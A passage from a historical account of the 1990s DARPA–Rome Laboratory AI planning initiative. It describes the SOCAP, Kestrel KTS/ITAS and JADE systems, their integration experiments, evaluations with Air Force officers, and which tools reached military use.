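### Experiments with final exams

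The demonstration also exposed weaknesses in SIPE-2. The program could put one action before another but could not require two to start together, so it could not specify that an unloading team should arrive with the first cargo aircraft. It also could not rank the units eligible for a mission. The sponsors and contractors responded with technology integration experiments, in which two or more groups combined their programs and then tested the combination against a baseline in a "final exam."

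In one experiment, SRI connected SOCAP to Tachyon, a General Electric program for reasoning about time. After each level of planning, Tachyon narrowed the range between the earliest and latest times for every action until the times were consistent or it found a contradiction. It found contradictions in plans that SOCAP had already produced. Those plans could not have worked without changing the dates when units were available or choosing different units. SRI later made Tachyon a permanent part of SIPE-2.

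Another experiment used DITOPS, Carnegie Mellon's constraint-based transport scheduler. A TPFDD normally fixes the ports and whether each load goes by air or sea. For large operations, planners' rule of thumb was 20% by air and 80% by sea. The researchers left some of these choices open and told DITOPS which units had to arrive before others, instead of giving it estimated dates. DITOPS avoided some overloaded ports and used spare aircraft to bring cargo in sooner. BBN reports this as a success but doesn't say how much sooner the cargo arrived, and its accounts of the other experiments also give few numbers.

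BBN and ISX built the Common Prototyping Environment to make such combinations easier. It began as an online library of software and military data, which grew to more than 300 items. In May 1993 they added a testbed in which programs at different laboratories could work on the same plan over the internet. A researcher could run a problem with Tachyon, swap in a rival program from Honeywell, and compare how long each took.

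The programs exchanged plans in a common language, the Knowledge Representation Specification Language (KRSL, pronounced "carousel"). A KRSL description of one step in a plan gave the method, the enemy unit concerned, the goal it served, the latest day it could end and the smaller steps within it. Without a common language, twelve programs that all exchanged data would need up to 132 one-way translators, one for each ordered pair. KRSL reduced this to 24, one into the language and one out of it for each program. The first version took 20 minutes to send a deployment plan of about 1.5 megabytes. Better encoding cut this to two minutes.

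By 1995 the testbed held programs from ten companies and universities. BBN and its partners acknowledged that most of these programs applied AI techniques older than the initiative, and that some university researchers had found the environment less useful than hoped, partly because it was large and arrived late. The university work ranged widely, and much of it was a long way from a working deployment planner. AAAI's contents list for the initiative's 1996 volume includes papers on planning under uncertainty, simulating plans with probability networks, and a software robot for searching the internet.

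### A much faster scheduler

The Kestrel Institute, a computer science laboratory in California, wrote a formal description of a valid transport schedule, then used a program called KIDS to generate scheduling software from it semi-automatically. In a paper reprinted in BBN's report, Mark Burstein of BBN and Douglas Smith of Kestrel reported that the resulting scheduler, KTS, solved a typical problem with 10,000 movement requirements in one to three minutes. JFAST, a feasibility estimator already in military use, took 2.5 hours, and two military schedulers took 36 hours.

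KTS built a schedule one movement at a time and checked the limits after every choice. Suppose a load must be unloaded by noon, the flight takes three hours and unloading takes one, so the aircraft must leave by 8 a.m. If an earlier job will occupy that aircraft for five hours, it must start by 3 a.m. If the earlier job's cargo won't be ready until 4 a.m., the aircraft cannot do both jobs in that order, and the program can discard every schedule that contains this combination without building it. Some of Kestrel's schedulers examined several hundred thousand partial schedules a second, while some other AI schedulers examined only a few.

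KTS was at least 50 times as fast as JFAST and 700 times as fast as the two schedulers. Burstein and Smith don't say what computers the programs ran on or whether they all modelled the same details, so the difference in speed may not be due to the method alone. KTS's schedules satisfied every constraint Kestrel had specified, but a real transport office also has unwritten constraints.

In 1994 BBN and Kestrel applied the method in an office of this kind at the headquarters of the Pacific Air Forces in Hawaii, which scheduled 26 C-130 cargo aircraft. Their In-Theater Airlift Scheduler (ITAS) ran on an Apple laptop and handled 23 constraints, covering runway lengths, parking spaces, loading teams and crews, who could work up to 16 hours and then had to rest for 12. On small test problems, with about ten aircraft and 50 flights, it took 5 to 30 seconds. BBN writes that it did in minutes what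 had taken the schedulers hours each day. ITAS could not plan a cargo trip with a stopover, and it could only add flights to the end of an aircraft's schedule. Fixing one flight in place also fixed all of that aircraft's earlier flights.

### Air campaigns and the "black box"

The third demonstration, TARGET, gave planners a shared database and a map for building a plan together. Its test scenario was an evacuation of civilians. The fourth demonstration turned from transport to air campaigns. ISX's Air Campaign Planning Tool (ACPT) led planners from broad objectives, through an analysis of what the enemy most depended on, to a prioritised list of targets. The tool helped them write and organise a plan, but they still had to work out its contents.

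SRI proposed that SOCAP could do some of that work. It estimated that turning objectives into specific tasks took more than half the effort of producing an air campaign plan. In the combined system, ACPT sent SOCAP a set of objectives, and SOCAP returned alternative tasks that obeyed rules of engagement, such as a ban on strikes within 5 km of civilian population centres. The two programs were hard to combine at first because ACPT treated each objective separately, while SIPE-2 looked for connections between them. For example, destroying one air defence site might protect attacks on several targets. SRI had to write complex code to split SIPE-2's plans into separate options for ACPT and then recombine the user's choices.

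SRI wanted the evaluation to show whether the system worked as a military planner would, how its plans compared with human ones, how fast it would be on a realistic problem, and what it lacked. The official final exam, at Rome Laboratory in November 1994, involved little contact with potential users, so SRI repeated the demonstration in March 1995 for two officers from Checkmate, an Air Force planning group in Washington that used ACPT. The officers gave useful opinions, but the session produced no measurements of speed or plan quality.

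Colonel Bob Plebanek liked how SOCAP displayed the links between tasks, but he found its actions hard to follow and was uncomfortable handing control to a "black box". He wanted to know what criteria it used and what each alternative would cost. Elsewhere in the report, Bienkowski describes SOCAP's ability to work as a "black box" behind another program as an achievement. It was an achievement in software engineering, but the officer responsible for the plan needed to see how SOCAP reached its decisions. SRI concluded that it should add explanations to SOCAP before adding more military knowledge.

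### How much a planner should know

SOCAP relied on knowledge that people had to collect and encode for each type of problem. Builders of such systems argued that this knowledge was necessary for real problems. A military plan involves limited fuel and aircraft, many simultaneous actions, and political consequences that only a person can judge. An officer can also follow a plan more easily if it uses familiar ideas such as "achieve air superiority".

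Other researchers preferred general planners, which work from little more than a list of possible actions, because they need much less preparation for a new problem, can find solutions the experts never thought of, and can be compared on the same tests. By 1998 the best could handle problems with up to 10^19 possible configurations. Nine packages, five trucks, two aircraft and 15 locations are enough to produce a problem of this class, whereas a medium-sized TPFDD had 7,000 movements. General planners have since improved a great deal, and from 2002 their standard input language could describe durations and numerical quantities, which answered part of the objection.

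The initiative's experience partly supports both sides. Plebanek's complaints were about explanation and control, which faster search would not have fixed. But SRI encoded only a small part of a realistic air campaign, and Bienkowski writes that a proper evaluation of the plans would have needed more knowledge engineering than the contract could cover. Kestrel's approach was a compromise that combined a formal description containing detailed knowledge of airlift with a general search method.

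### What reached military use

The table gives the furthest stage for which there is reasonable evidence.

| System | Purpose | Furthest stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOCAP | Drafting courses of action | Demonstrated, 1992–1995 |
| TARGET | Planning in groups | Demonstrated |
| ITAS | Scheduling airlift within a region | Prototype, shown in exercises in 1994 and 1995 |
| ACPT | Planning air campaigns | Prototype with users at Checkmate by 1995 |
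| LOGGEN | Calculating supplies for a deployment | Added to DART for operational use by 1995 |
| JADE | Building a TPFDD from past plans | Prototype in 1999, later linked to the military's command system |
| Advanced Logistics Project | Planning supply and transport | Demonstrated |

Of these, LOGGEN, from MITRE, is one of the few that clearly entered service. ACPT's status is less clear. AIAI, the University of Edinburgh's institute for applied AI, was working with ISX on a testbed for it in 1996, so development continued after Checkmate had begun using it.

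JADE, the Joint Assistant for Development and Execution, has the best-documented link to the research. BBN built it within the initiative from three existing programs: MITRE's library of past force packages, Carnegie Mellon software that adapted old plans, and a University of Maryland system for searching large knowledge bases. A planner dragged a force package from an earlier operation onto a map, and JADE identified what needed changing for the new mission. This approach resembled the case-based planning that Hammond had argued for. BBN later connected JADE to the Global Command and Control System, which hosted JOPES, but it is unclear whether planners ever used it routinely.

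In the late 1990s, DARPA's Advanced Logistics Project represented military organisations as software agents that passed tasks to one another. Its main legacy was Cougaar, an open-source framework for building such systems. The project shared a sponsor and a contractor, BBN, with the initiative, but that is not enough to make it a descendant of the initiative.

AMP is DART's most likely successor at USTRANSCOM. BBN and its partners seem to have called a system of that name "a successor to DART" in 1995, though the wording is ambiguous. USTRANSCOM's 2024 procurement notice, *Analysis of Mobility Platform*, describes AMP as a suite of simulation and optimisation tools, one of which assesses transportation feasibility. Argonne National Laboratory, which helped develop the suite, lists the feasibility of operational plans first among the things USTRANSCOM needs to evaluate. BBN has also worked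 on AMP. *Robust and Flexible Air Mobility Scheduling Using Stochastic Simulation-Based Assessment*, by Hussain, Shapiro and colleagues, describes prototype software to let AMP produce airlift schedules. USTRANSCOM therefore still routinely uses software to do DART's job, but there is no good evidence that this software includes any of DART's code.

Carnegie Mellon's scheduling research may have gone further. *AMC Barrelmaster Scheduling*, from the university's Robotics Institute, reports that the Air Force's Air Mobility Command installed the institute's Barrel Allocator, which assigned missions to air wings, for testing by its staff. The command planned to put it into service in August 1999 as part of the Consolidated Air Mobility Planning System, which the Air Force's fiscal 2018 budget described as the command's primary planning and scheduling tool. If that plan was carried out, an AI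 scheduler from one of the initiative's laboratories entered daily use, though it may not have been based on the initiative's software.

The military is again testing AI for this kind of work. In August 2024, Air Mobility Command was testing ARTIV, an airlift planning tool, and an officer told Breaking Defense (2024) that the command would integrate it for crisis planning. Montalbano (2025), in *AFRL picks up the pace of combat planning through use of AI*, reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory, which absorbed Rome Laboratory in 1997, is testing APEX GEAR, a prototype that uses gaming technology to plan air operations. BBN, now part of the defence company RTX, built the prototype. RTX's *Planning, Modeling & Logistics* lists the Kestrel Institute as a partner in similar work for the laboratory. Some of the same organisations are involved, but nothing published shows that the new tools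 grew out of the old ones.

DART itself is now mainly cited as an example. Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning* credits it with cutting the time to create deployment plans from four days to hours, a larger improvement than the three days to one that BBN reported. It also repeats the doubtful claim about intelligent agents. Air planning has changed less than the researchers of the 1990s hoped. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, proposes using AI to shorten the planning of each day's air sorties, which still follows a decades-old 72-hour timeline.
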